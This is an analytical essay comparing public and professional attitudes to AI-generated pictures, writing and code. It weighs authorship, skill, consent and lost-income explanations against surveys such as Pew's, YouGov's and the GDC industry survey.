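The authorship view and the skill view lead to the same judgment in many cases, including oil paintings and instruction manuals. They differ on work that is personal but easy to make, and on work that is hard to make but expresses nothing.

| Work that AI does | If people value rare skill | If people want a human author |
|---|---|---|
| A message of condolence | Weak reaction, as anyone can write one | Strong |
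| A politician's speech | Moderate | Strong |
| An intricate wallpaper pattern | Strong | Weak |
| A product description | Weak | Weak |

If people object to AI-generated work because it lacks a human author, personal and political writing by AI should offend them as much as AI art does, while background images and routine text should offend them little. A pollster could check this by asking the same people about AI-generated speeches, news reports and paintings. Improving the quality of the images would not reduce the objection, because even a flawless AI image lacks a human author.

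Political speeches show that the view needs a clearer account of what an author is. Politicians have long employed speechwriters, and audiences do not usually feel cheated, because the politician takes responsibility for the words. People also sign birthday cards whose verses a stranger wrote. If taking responsibility for the words is enough, a politician could also adopt a chatbot's draft. But if the person claiming the words must have written them, speechwriters are a problem too. Perhaps people mind AI writing mostly when the sender lets them think it is the sender's own, in which case labelling it as AI-written would remove much of the offence.

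Kreuzbauer and colleagues group love letters with gifts, whose value comes from the relationship between two people, and treat art differently because a painting can mean something to strangers. They also don't think using a machine automatically spoils an artwork. A sculptor can have machines carve the marble, provided that the sculptor decided what each piece would express. By that test, an artist who spends weeks steering a model could still be the picture's author, with a stronger claim than someone who types ten words and takes the first result.

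### Programmers who love their code

Many programmers take pride in an elegant program and can recognise a colleague's style, so code is not purely functional. Siev and Teeny list programming, advertising and cooking among the jobs that mix art and science. Even with functional objects such as wine glasses and watches, the maker mattered to people when the description drew attention to the object's meaning.

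The best reply is that a programmer may see another person's mind in the code, but a customer sees only the app. This explains why the public is calm about AI code, but not why programmers are. The view implies that a programmer who regards code as a personal statement should resent AI code much as an illustrator resents AI pictures. Some programmers do object. In a blog post on a survey of game developers, Ziva quotes a former manager who thinks AI should not be used for either art or coding. Many others may enjoy the craft without regarding the result as a statement, partly because they expect better code to replace theirs before long.

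Researchers could test the view that art needs a human author and code does not by describing the same program to some people as a feat of engineering and to others as its author's artistic vision, then revealing that AI wrote it. If the view is right, the second group should be more disappointed.

### Illustrations with a job to do

Much illustration is functional too. Illustrators draw diagrams for manuals, pictures for advertisements, and concept art for games. Concept art shows the production team what to build, and players may never see it. If people wanted a human author only for the sake of expression, they would accept AI in all of these, and the illustrators who make them would have been as calm as programmers.

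The skull poster partly answers this. People who wanted it for teaching still preferred the human's version, though only half as strongly, so they may also feel some reluctance about an AI diagram. The *Terraria* shirt is easier to explain, because Granulo and colleagues say people use clothing, among other things, to express themselves. The fans wanted a shirt that expressed something about them and the game they loved, and may not have wanted that expression to come from a machine. The company's ban on AI in product design makes sense for the same reason.

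The protest by concept artists does not fit the authorship view. Their drawings are mostly made for use in a production, yet they were prominent among those who objected in 2022, and the loss of commissions explains their objection better than the loss of a human author does. Buyers of functional pictures, however, have behaved much as the authorship view would predict. Total sales rose on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg studied once it admitted labelled AI images. Those buyers knew they were buying AI images, although people who later saw the pictures in a brochure may not have known how they were made.

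## Whether the public judges AI images more harshly than AI text or code

The four explanations so far are meant to explain why people react more strongly to AI images than to AI text or code. Illustrators certainly reacted more strongly than programmers, but it is less clear that the rest of the public did. Some psychologists think much of the opposition to AI comes from one general moral attitude, which people apply to pictures, chatbots and legal tools alike while giving different reasons for each. If so, the public may not object to images more than to text or code, and the four explanations would apply only to the professions.

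### The case for a single attitude

The main evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a four-study paper by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. In the first study, they measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified food, which have faced moral opposition for decades. The sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

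The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Outright opponents were a minority, at between 6% and 44%. Most of them had what psychologists call a moralised attitude, a view about right and wrong that does not change when the costs and benefits do. They would still object if AI proved beneficial, and they thought that a little of it was as wrong as a lot and that it was wrong whatever the local customs. Yet when asked why they objected, they typically gave practical reasons. On this account, those were not their real reasons, so an opponent who gives up a complaint about water use will soon raise another, such as accuracy.

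People's answers also predicted what they did later. The researchers recruited some of the same people again, 75 and 573 days after the surveys, for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moralisation. Many of them therefore seem to have meant what they said, since they gave up a benefit to act on it.

Introducing an essay by his former doctoral student Oldemburgo de Mello, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), the psychologist Michael Inzlicht stresses that people who moralise AI are a minority, however loud. A poll of 1,000 Americans in early 2025, reported in Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* (2025), suggests much the same. In it, 39% called AI neither moral nor immoral, 36% leaned towards immoral and 25% towards moral. Only 8% called it extremely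 immoral.

### What a single factor can show

The claim that people have one attitude to different uses of AI depends on structural equation modelling, a statistical method for testing whether a hidden variable, or factor, could explain why people's answers correlate. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others too, and that a single factor described this pattern better than a separate attitude to each use.

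This finding is about how people differ from each other, so everyone could still judge pictures more harshly than text. The scores below are invented, and 7 means the strongest opposition.

| | AI pictures | AI text | AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Second person | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Third person | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The first person is always the most opposed and the third always the least, so the answers correlate perfectly and a single factor explains them completely. But all three people object most to images. A factor model of this kind is designed to compare people (the rows), so we have to compare images, text and code (the columns) to find out whether the public treats images differently.

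The single factor also doesn't show that people's reasons are excuses. Suppose someone believes that every generative model takes people's work without asking. That person would oppose AI art and chatbots alike, and learning that the models were useful wouldn't change their mind, since most people don't excuse a theft because the thief used the money well. In the data, this would look the same as a gut reaction, even though the person had a reason and applied it consistently. According to Inzlicht, Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that refusing to weigh costs and benefits could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what we know about AI.

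An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered two studies, contained a hint of a difference between pictures and text. Most opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI disregarded the risks and benefits, but this was not true of chatbots, the fourth use studied. The later version, which has more samples, describes most opponents of AI in general this way, so the exception may not have lasted. Neither version included code.

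Other research suggests that people distinguish sharply between uses of AI. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 589 Americans to each rate 12 uses from a list of 100, on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear bombs averaged 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant averaged 6.01. Differences between the uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, which is a lot for an opinion survey and much more than we would expect if people mainly reacted to the word "AI". The list included some extreme cases, though, so the differences between ordinary uses are probably smaller.

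*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies, similarly found that attitudes depend heavily on what the AI is for, and that people like it better when it adds to human ability than when it replaces human judgement. But only 8 of the studies were about art and design and only 16 were about generative AI, so these findings come mostly from fields such as security and healthcare.

### Speeches, news articles, paintings and songs

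The best-known poll that allows some comparison between media is Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*. From 9 to 15 June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel it recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. It asked people to imagine seven situations and say whether finding out afterwards that AI had been involved would change how they felt.

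| What people find out | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to write a candidate's speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| AI will decide whether they get a loan | 57% | 35% |
| AI wrote a news article that informed them | 56% | 36% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| They had been talking to a customer service chatbot | 41% | 53% |
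| AI created a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

Both written items rank above the painting, which doesn't fit the idea that the public judges images most harshly. The order also doesn't fit the idea that people mainly value rare skills, because most people would find a painting harder to produce than a news article. The speech result is what we would expect if people want a human author for personal and political words, though it could also come from a general distrust of politicians.

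However, the questions differ in more than the medium. People who heard about the speech said whether they would like the candidate less, while those who heard about the painting said whether they would like the painting less. Someone can think worse of a politician for using AI and still think the speech was good. AI also made the whole painting but only helped with the speech, and that difference should, if anything, have made the painting look worse.

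The items also serve different purposes. Voters use a speech to judge what a candidate thinks, and readers need a news article to be true. A painting can't mislead its owner in the same way, so people have less to worry about when a machine makes it. Pew notes that Americans had already told it they disliked AI in politics and journalism, which suggests that the answers partly reflect the subject. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the medium, a pollster would need to compare something like a campaign poster and a campaign speech from the same candidate.

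The painting and the song are a fairer comparison, because both are art and Pew asked about them in nearly the same way. The painting did worse by 11 points, which is some evidence that people mind AI pictures more than AI music. But Pew did not ask about poems, novels or code.

Young adults were much more negative about AI art than older people. Among people under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. Websites with a young audience will therefore make the public seem a good deal more hostile to AI art than it is.

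Reactions also differed by race. The AI painting put off 54% of white adults, 49% of Asian adults, 40% of Hispanic adults and 34% of black adults. The gap between white and black adults was 20 points for both the painting and the news article, where the figures were 62% and 42%. So white Americans seem to be more negative than black Americans about AI in both media, roughly as the single-attitude theory would predict.

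### Film scripts and special effects

A film contains writing, pictures and music, so asking about different jobs on the same film removes some of the problems with Pew's questions. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) did this in early April with 1,082 American citizens from its opt-in panel. Each person judged a random 10 of 15 ways for filmmakers to use AI, so about 720 people judged each use. These are some of the results.

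| Use of AI in a film | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing all the actors | 14% | 71% |
| Writing the script | 33% | 50% |
| Composing the score | 36% | 47% |
| Generating all visuals and sound from a human's script | 36% | 44% |
| Editing footage and assembling scenes | 47% | 32% |
| Generating visual effects | 63% | 22% |
| Translating for subtitles | 65% | 22% |

Half of the respondents objected to an AI script but only 22% objected to AI subtitles, though both are text. With pictures, too, twice as many people objected to AI making everything on the screen as to AI making the visual effects. So the medium predicts very little here, and it matters much more whether AI takes over a part of the film that people think of as somebody's creation. Filmmakers have also used computers for effects for decades, and most viewers may not see much difference between that and AI.

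Luminate's *AI & Media* (July 2026), a report on American audiences, draws a similar distinction. Luminate, which sells data on the entertainment industry, found that acceptance depends on the type of media, how much of the work AI does, and whether the process seems creative or technical. Listeners and viewers were most uncomfortable when AI generated something entirely or replaced a human performer. Disagreements were starkest among young people, which qualifies Pew's results, where the young look simply hostile.

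Survey evidence on advertising is less clear because the pollsters did not ask about text and images separately. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* reports that 49% of Americans had a negative view of businesses using AI to make advertisements and 19% had a positive view, based on a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup. Three-quarters would accept AI for brainstorming and early drafts if the business disclosed it. Only 53% would accept it for the finished text, images or videos, but because this was one question, the result doesn't show whether images lowered acceptance. Most respondents (62%) called AI-made people and voices unacceptable even with disclosure. Adults under 30 were more critical of AI advertising than the public overall, with 66% holding a negative view.

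The public seems less hostile than an illustrator might have expected. Most people seem not to mind much if a machine makes the slogans and product photographs that businesses pay someone to produce, as long as it doesn't pretend to be a person.

### Art made with AI and art made by AI

Pollsters get different answers depending on how much a person contributed to the work. The novelist Deni Ellis Béchard and the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman surveyed 150 Americans on Prolific, a paid research site, for the Scientific American article *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*. They asked people to name a favourite work of art, and the answers included *The Starry Night*, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the television series *Twin Peaks*. They then asked how people would feel if they learned that AI had made the work with no human involvement.

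About 62% would like it less and 32% would feel the same. That is more negative than Pew's 49% for a painting, but the two questions are hard to compare because people are already attached to a favourite work and may know its maker's story, while Pew asked about an imaginary painting. Béchard and Kreiman did not report whether people who had chosen a picture were more disappointed than people who had chosen a book.

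When asked whether people who make art with AI are artists, 13% of respondents said yes and 31% said no. The largest group, 42%, said yes only if the person gave the AI significant guidance. Most of this group would presumably not object to an illustrator who used an image generator for part of a picture and then worked on it.

Béchard and Kreiman also asked which kinds of art AI could acceptably create. Digital art was the most common answer, chosen by more than a third of respondents, and poetry and fiction were close behind. Podcasts, television and films came last. The margin of error in a sample of 150 is about eight points, so the order of the top three means little, but digital art would probably not have ranked first if people were especially hostile to AI images. Béchard and Kreiman suspect that people accept the top three forms because early commercial systems produced them easily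 and people grew used to them.

People's answers about their own use of AI show a similar lack of hostility to image tools. YouGov asked whether people had ever used AI for various tasks and, if not, whether they would consider it.

| Task | Have done it | Would not consider it |
|---|---|---|
| Create or edit images | 31% | 37% |
| Draft or proofread written content | 24% | 39% |
| Write an email to someone | 20% | 52% |
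| Generate poetry or lyrics | 13% | 56% |
| Assist in coding | 11% | 52% |

More people had used AI to make or edit images than to draft or proofread text, and almost equal shares ruled these uses out. Resistance was 19 points higher for poetry than for images. The coding figure, 52% of Americans, is the least informative, because most people never write programs and will rule out help with one whether or not they disapprove of AI code. Refusing to use a tool is also only loosely related to thinking it's wrong. Plenty of people would happily make a silly picture for a friend but object to a publisher using the same tool for a book cover.

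In the same poll, 31% of people thought they could always or usually tell a photo of a real person from an AI image, while 25% thought they could do so for human and AI text. Romero argued that artists were angrier because the sources of a picture are easier to see than those of a paragraph. The poll result fits this argument, but a six-point gap is weak support for it. The poll also measured only how well people think they can tell the difference, and its image question covered only photographs.

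### Which jobs people want to protect

People might not mind looking at an AI picture but still want society to keep employing artists. In *Performance or Principle*, an October 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School set out to distinguish people who oppose AI because it isn't good enough yet from people who would oppose it however good it was. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who between them judged 940 occupations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. They matched their sample to census figures, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026).

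Each participant read the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly chosen occupations. For each one, they said whether AI, with its current abilities, should help workers with the main tasks of the job, and whether it should do those tasks instead of them. They then answered the same questions about an imagined AI that did the job better than humans and at a far lower cost.

A majority supported automation in 30% of the occupations at first and in 58% once the AI was better and cheaper. The increase suggests that much of the resistance is really doubt about quality. Support for AI as a helper was nearly universal, at 94–96%, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

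Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance with seven statements, such as that a job "should remain off-limits to machines" however advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7 and called a job morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 4, the neutral midpoint. *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) says about 12% of jobs met this standard. Clergy scored 5.91 and childcare workers 5.86, while search marketing strategists, who help websites appear in search results, scored 2.31, according to Search Engine Journal.

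Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) lists artists with childcare providers, clergy and funeral workers among those whose jobs the public most wants humans to keep doing. This is the strongest support in any of these polls for the idea that the public treats art as special. It also helps explain how people can buy AI pictures and still side with artists, because they can want a profession to survive without paying its prices.

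However, the result for artists can't show that people protect pictures more than prose or code. That would require comparing artists with writers, translators and programmers, and the survey is poorly suited to this because it has only about 25 ratings per occupation (23,570 ratings of 940 occupations). If people's scores for a job typically differ from the average by 1.8 points, a plausible assumption for a seven-point scale, the average of 25 scores could easily be wrong by 0.7 in either direction. Two occupations would have to differ by about a whole point before anyone could be confident that the difference was real. Clergy and search marketers differ by enough, but illustrators and novelists may well not.

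Another difficulty is that a job title covers many tasks. Someone who reads a description of an artist's job probably thinks of a painter with an exhibition, and might feel differently about a person who draws icons for an app. Downes and colleagues argue from their own research that people decide about AI task by task, using rough rules about what seems honest or fair. If the public does this too, people could want to protect "artists" without caring whether AI makes most of the pictures that working illustrators are paid for.

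### Ninety per cent against training without consent

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be able to train AI on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Among academics and industry staff who work on AI, 64% said no and 31% said yes.

Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners have a conflict of interest, since easy access to data helps their research and careers. Some may also think asking for permission is impractical, and may know more than the public about how much data a model needs. Even so, a clear majority of the practitioners in this sample agreed with the ArtStation protesters on the principle.

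The sample was small and self-selected, with 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners after filtering, most of them living in Europe. Loakman and Lin recruited them through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people answer each other's surveys, and asked them to pass the survey on. People who are angry about AI are more likely to click on a survey about it, so the true figure for the public is probably lower than 90%, but the bias seems unlikely to be big enough to reverse such a lopsided result.

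This result fits poorly with the view that consent explains why images provoke more anger. The question covered all public data, including text and code, and nearly everyone objected. Yet more than half of the public respondents used chatbots in their own time, compared with about a fifth who used image generators. If 90% object to the training and over 50% use chatbots, then at least 40% must do both. Those people disapprove of how companies made a chatbot but don't feel strongly enough to stop using it. Respondents may feel more strongly about pictures, which could partly explain why fewer of them use image generators, but it may also be that fewer people have a use for pictures. Loakman and Lin's question did not separate the media, so it can't show whether respondents object more to training on images.

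### Five qualities that might explain the pattern

Eriksson and colleagues tried to predict how acceptable people would find a use of AI from simpler judgements about it. Participants ticked which of five descriptions applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, and reducing accountability. The researchers took the share of people who ticked each description and fitted an equation to the average acceptability scores. For personal uses of AI, with each share written as a number from 0 to 1, it was

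acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risky + 2.72 × beneficial − 1.16 × dishonest − 1.59 × unnatural − 0.11 × less accountable

For a romantic relationship with an AI robot, for example, the shares were 0.42 for risky, 0.11 for beneficial, 0.26 for dishonest, 0.97 for unnatural and 0.12 for reducing accountability. These give a predicted average rating of 1.91, compared with an actual average of 1.89. Across all 100 uses, the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average ratings, even though the researchers left each use out of the calculation when predicting its rating. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. So people seem to judge AI uses by honesty and naturalness as well as by risks and benefits.

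The 91.4% is probably too high, because the same people ticked the descriptions and gave the ratings, and somebody who dislikes a use is more likely to call it dishonest. When Eriksson and colleagues removed this influence by giving equal weight to the people who accepted a use and those who rejected it, the five qualities still predicted a respectable 46.6%.

The equation could explain Pew's results. People might see an AI-assisted speech as dishonest, because the candidate delivers it as a personal statement. A news article by AI is risky if it is wrong, and it's unclear who would answer for the mistake. A painting carries little risk but may seem unnatural, and its benefit to the viewer is modest. Most people would probably see a code assistant as beneficial and not at all unnatural. People would then judge the speech most harshly, followed by the article, the painting and code, which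 is the order Pew found for the three it included.

But it's easy to assign such qualities after seeing the answers, and nobody has measured them for these cases. Eriksson and colleagues' 100 uses range from robot childcare to air traffic control and include no AI picture, novel or computer program. The nearest are an office assistant that drafts emails and a tool that improves the style of personal messages, both among the five uses people had the most experience with. Researchers could test the equation by adding an AI painting and an AI poem to the list. For example, if the share of people who called the painting unnatural was 30 percentage points higher than for the poem, and the two were otherwise alike, the painting should score about half a point lower.

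People may also judge AI images, text and code differently because they have more experience with some than others. People with more personal experience of AI tended to find its uses more acceptable overall (a correlation of 0.22), and the most familiar uses tended to be the most accepted. But people avoid what they dislike, so this doesn't show that using AI makes people like it. It's also unclear whether experience favours text, since more people in YouGov's poll had used AI to make or edit images than to draft or proofread writing.

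### The comparison that nobody has run

These polls don't support the claim that the public judges AI images more harshly than AI text. People objected more to AI in speeches and film scripts than in paintings and special effects, and on the only direct question about willingness to use the tools, they were no more reluctant to use them for images than for writing. The polls do suggest that people dislike AI in work they regard as somebody's personal creation. There is almost no evidence about code, because pollsters rarely ask the public about it.

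No published poll seems to have asked people the same question about a picture, a piece of writing and a program that serve the same purpose and were made with the same amount of AI. Such a poll would not be hard to run, since researchers would only need to choose items like these and show each respondent one at random.

| | Made to express something | Made to do a job |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A portrait of a friend as a birthday present | A diagram of how to assemble a shelf |
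| Text | A poem for the friend's birthday | Written instructions for the shelf |
| Code | A small game about the friend's life | A program that works out which shelf will fit |

Everyone would first read that the item was good and that they liked it, and then that AI had made it. They would all be asked whether they thought less of the item, whether they thought less of the person who gave or sold it to them, and whether making it this way was wrong. The item and the person need separate questions because Pew's speech question was about a person and its painting question was about an object. Those who said it was wrong would also be asked whether they would change their minds if it did a lot of good, as in Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' surveys.

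If the medium matters, people should judge the images more harshly than the text and code in both columns. If expression matters, they should judge the left-hand column more harshly in every row, including code. If people have a single attitude to AI, all six items should get about the same answers, and the remaining differences should be between people who like AI and people who don't. The public could also care about both medium and expression, for instance by objecting to AI portraits more than to AI poems while minding AI diagrams no more than AI-written instructions.

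If about half of people think less of an AI item, then detecting a five-point difference between two media takes about 1,570 answers for each medium, by the usual statistical standards. All three media would take about 4,700, and a sample the size of Pew's would be enough. Detecting a five-point change in that difference from one purpose to another would take about four times as many answers. Researchers could get these by giving each person four items instead of one, if they checked whether the first item influenced the rest. They should also recruit extra people under 30, who differ so much from older people on AI art that an average over all ages could hide a strong reaction to images in one generation and almost none in another.

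## Whether artists, writers and programmers differ, and whether lost work explains it

Researchers have asked artists, writers and programmers identical questions, and the three groups' answers differ less than their behaviour did in 2022. Lost work does not correspond closely to protest either, since translators lost work early and few people outside the trade noticed.

### Three professions in one industry

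The Game Developers Conference, a large trade event for people who make video games, surveys the industry every year. Its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026) asked more than 2,300 people what effect generative AI was having on the industry. Among visual and technical artists, 64% called the effect negative, as did 63% of designers and writers, whom the survey groups together, and 59% of programmers. Across all jobs, 52% called it negative and only 7% called it positive.

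These artists and programmers work on the same products, often for the same employers and under the same threat of layoffs, so comparing them removes many other differences between the two groups. Artists made up 16% of respondents and programmers 17%, or roughly 370 and 390 people. The five-point gap is too small to prove much, because a gap of up to seven points could easily arise by chance between groups of that size. The true gap could be zero, but it is unlikely to be much above 12 points.

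GDC also reports that the share of respondents with negative views rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. It warns that such comparisons are unreliable until 2027, because in 2026 it changed its questions and recruited more marketers, investors and support staff. The new recruits probably did not cause the rise, because executives and people in business operations were more favourable than developers, and adding more of them should have lowered the negative share. Opinion very likely worsened, but the size of the change is uncertain.

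The question was about the industry rather than the respondent's own job, so a programmer who likes code assistants could still answer "negative" out of concern for the artists on the same team. The way people use the tools suggests that many distinguish between AI for code and AI for art. Among respondents who used generative AI, 47% used it for help with code and only 19% to generate assets such as pictures and models. More than 1,600 people also described how they decide whether to use AI. According to GDC's summary, which an AI tool helped to produce, there was some support for using AI on tasks described as non-creative, such as code assistance. In about 30% of the answers, people opposed any use of AI.

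Games programmers dislike what AI is doing to games about as much as artists do, but the industry is still more willing to use AI for code than for art. Games programmers may be unusual, because few other programmers work beside illustrators every day.

### Whether artists object only to AI art

Defenders of image generators often accuse artists of a double standard. They say artists will happily let a chatbot write a product description, which puts a copywriter out of work, but talk about theft only when AI makes images. The best way to check this is to ask the same people about both kinds of tool.

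Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ORIBA*, asked 14 artists who draw their own characters to rate their attitude to AI dialogue systems such as ChatGPT and to AI image systems such as Midjourney, from 1 to 5. The artists had volunteered to try a chatbot that plays their characters, and they gave these ratings before trying it. Dialogue systems averaged 4.07 and image systems 3.07. Nobody rated dialogue systems below 3, while ratings of image systems ran from 1 to 5. The artists were about equally familiar with both, so unfamiliarity does not explain the gap.

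One participant explained that AI pictures incorporate many images used without permission and often plainly show the styles of the artists who made those images. Others thought that text left an artist more control, or that it did not affect the work they cared about making. But the sample was only 14 people, and anyone who detested chatbots was unlikely to volunteer for a 40-minute conversation with one. The one-point gap may therefore be larger than it would be among artists in general.

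A much larger survey suggests the opposite. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* covered 378 artists, most of whom had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of these, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 88% never used image generators. These figures are close, so few of the artists avoided image generators while using AI for text. Those who used text models did so for side tasks, such as finding marketing keywords for Amazon or transcribing meetings. But 99% of the artists disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly.

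This sample has the opposite bias. The researchers recruited mostly through the first author's social networks and presented the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. They admit this probably attracted people with strong negative views. The charge of a double standard thus applies to some artists, perhaps including many hobbyists, but not to the professionals most opposed to AI.

Even where the charge of hypocrisy fits, it is not always damning. Someone who objects to AI pictures because they flood the market for commissions can consistently use a chatbot for a task that nobody would have been paid to do. An artist who says that all training without permission is theft is harder to excuse for using a chatbot, since companies trained chatbots that way too. One marketing manager in the GDC survey admitted to being "hypocritical" for speaking out against AI while using ChatGPT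 to test ideas.

### Which tasks people would hand over

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own jobs. For each task they had done, workers first said how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do the task. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do it completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). Shao and colleagues counted a task as one workers wanted to automate if its average rating was above 3.

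By that standard, workers wanted to automate 46.1% of the 844 tasks, but only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. This sector includes editors and journalists as well as designers, so the result does not set artists apart from writers. Editors were the only one of 104 occupations whose members mostly said that human involvement was essential. Of the 20 tasks that workers least wanted to give up, four belonged to editors and four to graphic designers. "Write text, such as stories, articles, editorials, or newsletters" averaged 1.60, and creating designs and sample layouts averaged 1.78.

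Five of the 20 tasks that workers most wanted to automate came from computing jobs, but these were chores such as backing up websites, logging support requests and running routine network start-ups. Workers were less keen to automate a task closer to programming. Database administrators rated their desire to automate writing and coding database descriptions at 1.67, which is lower than graphic designers' rating for creating designs.

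This suggests that people in both fields want to keep the part of the job they regard as the craft, and that computing jobs contain more chores to hand over to AI. The averages are unreliable, however, because each task had only about eight ratings, and some had fewer. Three people answering 1, 2 and 2 would produce an average of 1.67. The answers also date from January to May 2025, when AI agents could do much less than they can now.

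Shao and colleagues also found that workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, but the one for enjoyment is at least as strong as the one for fear.

### Using a tool and approving of it

Counting users makes programmers seem far more favourable to AI than artists, but many people use tools that they distrust or even think it wrong to use. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, but only 33% trusted the accuracy of the results and 46% distrusted it. The share with a favourable view of the tools had fallen to 60%, from more than 70% in the two previous years.

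Clementine Collett of the University of Cambridge (2025) surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. A third used AI in their writing process, mostly for tasks such as looking things up, but about half thought it likely to replace their work entirely eventually.

| Group | Use | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Stack Overflow, 2025) | 84% use AI tools or plan to | 33% trust their accuracy, 46% distrust it |
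| Games workers (GDC, 2026) | 36% use generative AI in their job | 7% call its effect on the industry positive, 52% negative |
| British novelists (Collett, 2025) | 33% use it somewhere in their writing process | 51% think it likely to replace their work entirely |
| Visual artists (late 2025 to early 2026) | 15% ever use it in their work | 99% dislike it |

The questions differ too much to rank the professions by the last column. Trust in accuracy is a judgement about whether a tool works. A programmer who distrusts Copilot may think no worse of a colleague who uses it, and a better model would remove the complaint. In the same Stack Overflow survey, the most common frustration, mentioned by 66%, was with answers that are almost right but not quite. Many artists, by contrast, would object more strongly if the tools improved.

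Some artists use generative AI because they have to. "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired," a senior games artist in Ukraine told GDC. A games designer in California used it secretly for fear of colleagues' reactions. About a third of the 378 visual artists said employers or clients had encouraged them to use AI, and a similar share said employers or clients had discouraged it. Those under pressure to use it tended to have formal jobs, while freelancers more often had clients who forbade it. Art directors may refuse to hire illustrators they catch using AI, which gives illustrators a commercial reason to abstain that programmers lack.

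Surveys that define creative work broadly find much more AI use. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports that over half of creatives use AI, and that use is higher among those who can "afford to take the risk". *The state of the creative industry 2026* (May, 2026) describes professionals who use tools they don't trust. According to Gallup, artists seem to use AI mainly early on, to try out ideas and organise their work, and to make the finished piece themselves.

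Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) found that most creatives were undecided. The youngest were the least excited, while mid-career professionals and people already earning money from their work were among the most enthusiastic. Adobe sells AI tools, so it has an interest in describing opponents as undecided, but it had no obvious reason to invent the age pattern. A GDC survey of about 50 games students fits that pattern: 57% thought AI was harming the industry they hoped to join. People who are not yet established in a trade have the most to fear from a tool that does beginners' work.

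### How much work each profession has lost

If lost income explains the protests, the professions that lost the most income should have protested most. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, 46% said they had lost work because a client used AI instead, 14 percentage points more than in 2025 (Corrêa de Brito 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*). More than half said their income had fallen in the past 12 months. Over 60% had received a brief or a mood board (a collage of reference pictures) that a client had made with AI, and 36% had taken a job making a copy of an AI picture.

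The survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, probably overstates the losses. The Association of Illustrators said in its invitation that it would use the answers for campaigning, so illustrators who had lost work had more reason to reply. If it recruited the same way the year before, the rise in reported losses is better evidence than their level.

Photographers report even more lost work. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a survey by the Association of Photographers, also British, answered by about 600 of its roughly 3,000 members. The respondents' income had nevertheless risen by 10% in a year, although commissions had fallen. Someone who lost one small job counts the same in the 58% as someone who lost everything, so the figure shows how widely AI has spread but little about how much money photographers have lost. Among illustrators,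 The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) reports rising median earnings for full-timers in America and Britain but falling earnings for part-timers.

Data from hiring platforms don't depend on who chooses to answer a survey. *Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) compares job posts on a large freelance site for work that AI could do with posts for work that needs manual skill, before and after the new tools came out. It does this so that a general slump in hiring would not look like an effect of AI.

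| Type of freelance work | Tool | Fall in job posts, relative to manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | ChatGPT | 30% |
| Software, app and web development | ChatGPT | 21% |
| Graphic design and 3D modelling | Image generators | 17% |

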